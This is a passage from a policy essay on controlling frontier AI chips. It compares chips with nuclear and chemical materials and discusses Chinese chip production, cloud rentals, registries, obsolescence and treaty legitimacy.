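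*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and promoting cloud access instead, which would keep chips in a few large data centres that governments can easily track. This would simplify disposal because a few large owners would retire nearly all the chips. But IAPS notes that renting tends to cost more than owning and that a provider can suddenly cut off access. A university might also reasonably object to depending on a company whose models it wanted to study.

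Small owners could have lighter rules. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. But a smuggler could make fifty of them and collect 400 chips, as many as the Tampa group allegedly exported. Requiring an annual report would be harder to abuse than a complete exemption, and IAPS notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already requires one for some devices that contain radioactive material.

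A rule that required shredding only failed chips would place little burden on a university. At Delta's failure rate, a department with 64 A100s would have to send one away about every three and a half years.

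## Where chips differ from nuclear and chemical materials

Hendrycks and colleagues took the idea of verified decommissioning from nuclear and chemical arms control, so the case for it depends partly on how closely chips resemble nuclear and chemical materials. Chips are about as hard to make as enriched uranium and easier to count. But far more people have ordinary uses for chips, and they can use them from another country.

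### Are chips necessary and scarce?

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the computing power behind an AI model to the fissile material in a bomb, which influences the size of the explosion. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, and very few companies can make good ones. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

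High black-market prices also suggest that buyers lack good substitutes. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million.

But China has an AI chip industry of its own. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives these figures for sales there in 2025:

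| Maker | Chips sold in China | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |
| Others, mostly Chinese | about 560,000 | 14% |

The total of about 4 million presumably includes many chips too weak to count as frontier hardware. Bernstein, an investment bank, put Nvidia's 2025 share lower, at 40%, and expected it to fall to 8% in 2026. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that domestic chips had passed half the market. By the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026).

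Chinese companies can take a larger share of their home market without the total number of chips sold there rising. They sold about 1.6 million accelerators at home in 2025, and the research firm TrendForce expects their shipments of high-end chips to rise by more than 83% in 2026. If all their domestic sales grew by 83%, the total would reach about 3 million, about a million fewer than China bought from all suppliers in 2025.

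The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei as unable to keep up with demand. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but it and similar laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

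Electricity is probably not the constraint in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States. An H100 uses roughly one kilowatt, including cooling, so a quarter of China's capacity could run about 6 million of them.

So US controls still deprive China of a lot of computing power, though the loss should shrink as Huawei's chips improve. The company plans to sell a new generation in 2027 and another in 2028, each with twice the computing power of the last.

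Chinese production is less of a problem if the aim is to keep chips from terrorists. Russia and China have enriched their own uranium for decades, and non-proliferation has mostly survived because they guarded the material. China could guard its chips too. However, Huawei is exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, and an American registry wouldn't include those chips.

### Better algorithms and downloadable models

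Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling because researchers find more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for language models, this requirement halved about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in two years and about 55 in five.

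This is a serious problem for any rule meant to keep a particular capability out of reach. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly. It matters less to a government trying to stay ahead of a rival, because better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips.

The other difficulty is that people can copy what a chip produces. A kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and no control on chips can recall them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

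Running a published model takes much less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Not counting working memory, thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold it, or seven if someone compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. Both numbers are below the 16-chip threshold that MIRI chose for its draft treaty mainly with training in mind.

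Still, a dozen chips can serve only a limited number of users. A group that wanted to run thousands of copies of a model at once to search for software flaws would need far more chips. Once a dangerous model is public, chip controls can limit the scale of its misuse but probably can't prevent it altogether.

Kimi K3 is also evidence that good chips matter. A senior White House official accused its developer, Moonshot, of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If that is true, one of China's most successful developers still needed American chips.

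### Renting a chip instead of holding it

An inspector who finds all of a country's declared uranium in its proper place has good evidence that nobody has made a bomb with it, but finding every chip in its proper place reveals much less about how the chips have been used. A Chinese developer can sign a contract with a data centre in Norway, upload its software and data, train a model and download the weights without moving any chips. The registry, the physical inventory and the location check would all still show the chips where they should be.

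Until November 2026 this was generally legal, even for companies that needed a licence to obtain the same chips. The client briefing *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes the guidance under which they needed one.

One such deal emerged from the stock-market filings of Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance, which founded TikTok, used chips in Nscale's Norwegian data centre through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for its American share offering did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

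AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. Assuming a recent chip rents for $4 an hour, $3 billion would pay for about 17,000 chips for five years, or roughly 39,000 H100-equivalents from one mid-sized rental company. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had delivered 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for all rental companies. BIS's enforcement staff did not begin listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips until the summer of 2026.

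The November rule covers deals of this size, since two thousand B200s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 72 million, six times the limit above which a data centre serving Chinese companies needs a licence. Four days before the rule came out, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent chips abroad because they expected new restrictions.

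It is less certain whether the rule will last. Congress gave BIS powers over the movement of goods, and Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether the agency could police cloud computing. BIS has therefore tied its requirement to the export of the chips or a later change in their use, rather than to the rental itself. The House has passed a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable".

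Rentals may also continue under licence, since BIS will consider each application on its merits. The exemption for recommender systems is another difficulty, because counting chips would not show how they are used. If ByteDance said it was using rented chips to choose videos for TikTok, an inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing. Nvidia has set its own quota of 51% non-Chinese customers for its rental partners, but a partner could meet it and still rent thousands of chips to Chinese companies.

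It still matters who holds the chip, though. A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer, keep records of how the chips are used and take them back when the contract ends. Nobody can do this with a smuggled chip. If the United States could supervise rental companies properly, renting chips to Chinese companies might be safer than selling them. The main limitation is that nobody can take back a model after the customer has downloaded it.

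### Can rules be strict when so many people use chips?

Governments control nuclear material tightly even though it is widely used. About 440 power reactors run on it. The IAEA applies safeguards to more than 200,000 significant quantities at roughly 1,300 sites, and most of this material is plutonium in used reactor fuel. Widely traded chemicals come in much larger amounts.

| Material | Approximate scale | A quantity that matters to regulators |
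|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material under safeguards | More than 200,000 significant quantities | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Chlorine | Tens of millions of tonnes a year | None, unless someone intends it as a weapon |
| Phosgene | Several million tonnes a year | 30 tonnes a year at one plant |
| Frontier AI chips | 20.2 million in existence | 300, to reach MIRI's training limit in about 100 days |

Twenty million chips would make up about 67,000 clusters of 300, which is fewer than the number of significant quantities of nuclear material that the IAEA already monitors. A few large companies own most of the chips. Tracking them would cost little relative to their price. Even at ten times the $12 million a year that CNAS estimated in 2023, a registry would cost about $6 per chip a year.

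Most reactor fuel is low-enriched uranium, which is useless in a bomb without further enrichment. AI chips such as the H100 have no comparable civilian version, and the same chip that answers a student's question could help to train a dangerous model. Limiting the connections between groups of chips would come closest to creating such a version, but owners would lose much of the flexibility they paid for.

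Chemical regulation may therefore be a better model than uranium controls for chips in everyday use. Factories need phosgene to make plastics, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Governments declare the large plants and inspectors visit some of them, but nobody tracks every kilogram. A similar system for chips would count those in large clusters carefully and mostly leave small owners alone. It would suit export controls but be too loose for a treaty that requires finding 300 hidden chips.

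### How long the danger lasts

Half of any quantity of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years. Governments that store it have to guard it more or less forever, which is a strong argument for disposing of it. A chip, by contrast, falls behind newer models within a few years. It takes eighteen of Nvidia's V100s, launched in 2017, to match one B200 from 2024.

Most chips become outdated long before they break. At the 0.45% annual failure rate measured on the Delta supercomputer, about 96% would still work after ten years, and even at 5% a year, 60% would. An owner could therefore pool old chips to make up for their slower speed.

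At 20% of peak speed, to allow for slow connections, a pool of 100,000 V100s would take about fifteen months to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training that Belfield says had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny by 2024. The chips alone would draw 30 megawatts, so the site would be fairly easy to spot. A pool of 2,000 V100s would draw only 0.6 megawatts, so satellites would probably miss it, and it could reach MIRI's lower limit of 10^24 operations in about eight months.

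Unlike stored plutonium, old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, then five years from now one A100 could do what takes about 180 today. Its owner would still be far behind the leading laboratories, which would have the same algorithms and much better hardware. But someone who wanted a specific dangerous capability, rather than the best model, might find the old chip more useful each year.

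The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a useful precedent for obsolete hardware. It lets countries treat weapons made before 1925 as toxic waste, along with those made between 1925 and 1946 that have deteriorated too much to use. Chip regulators could make a similar distinction, but they would have to revise the cut-off more often.

### Are chips easier to control than raw materials?

Chips are in some ways easier to track than nuclear and chemical materials. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that chips are "human-designed products, not inert raw substances". Working chips can authenticate themselves, and inspectors can count them without the measurement errors that complicate plutonium accounting.

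These advantages are greatest when the chip works and its owner cooperates. Uranium and plutonium, by contrast, can be detected to some extent without their owner's cooperation. Both are radioactive, so border guards can look for them with detectors, although shielding can hide highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can also wipe a cloth over a surface and find traces of enrichment work that ended months earlier.

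A boxed accelerator emits nothing unusual, looks much like other electronics on an X-ray, and leaves no lasting trace in a warehouse after someone removes it. Heat and electricity use become obvious only when thousands of chips run together. Chips are therefore harder to search for than uranium, although they are easier to account for. This makes it more important to record them from the start and to check any claim that one has been destroyed.

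Chips that report on themselves also bring the security risk that Luke O'Grady warned about, whereas nobody can hack a fuel rod.

### One country's rules

The nuclear and chemical systems rest on treaties that give governments something in return for accepting duties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Many countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more even-handed because every member must destroy its chemical weapons.

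Most chip controls are American rules that other countries had no vote on. They also favour American companies. Chips going to US-headquartered companies in the five newly restricted countries need no licence, but they are subject to reporting, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The June version of the Chip Security Act would not cover chips inside the United States, so foreign owners would face checks that most American owners would not.

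Chip controls can still be legitimate and succeed even though they began with a few suppliers. Nuclear export controls began the same way, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, has never been a treaty. But those suppliers were backing up a treaty that most countries eventually joined, and chips have no equivalent treaty.

Chinese officials have treated tracking as a threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, then demanded convincing proof that the chips were secure. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

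These complaints partly serve China's interest in promoting its own chips, but its worry about tracking isn't unreasonable. If every licensed H200 reported its location to an American company, US officials might learn where China's large clusters were. China has also shown that it can refuse American hardware. Tom's Hardware reports in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* that deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began only as Beijing loosened its own block on imports.

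American allies and partners have said more about limits on buying chips than about tracking them. When the Biden administration published its diffusion rule in January 2025, the European Commission objected that EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits. Singapore's government said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies there to take them into account. Malaysia went further in July 2025, when it began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or trans-ship high-performance American AI chips. That is more than twice the notice MIRI's draft treaty would require for moving chips. Malaysia's rule suggests that some governments will help with tracking if they can run it themselves.

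A treaty depends on its members' willingness to enforce it. The blogger thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that North Korea and others built nuclear weapons because they correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop them. He thinks governments may be even less willing to act over superintelligence, which is harder to define than a bomb.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the best chips only if they regulated advanced AI and accepted international inspections. This resembles the nuclear bargain, and many countries might accept the offer while Nvidia's chips remain far better than Huawei's. The offer will be less attractive if Huawei catches up, so the United States probably has more to bargain with now than it will in five years.
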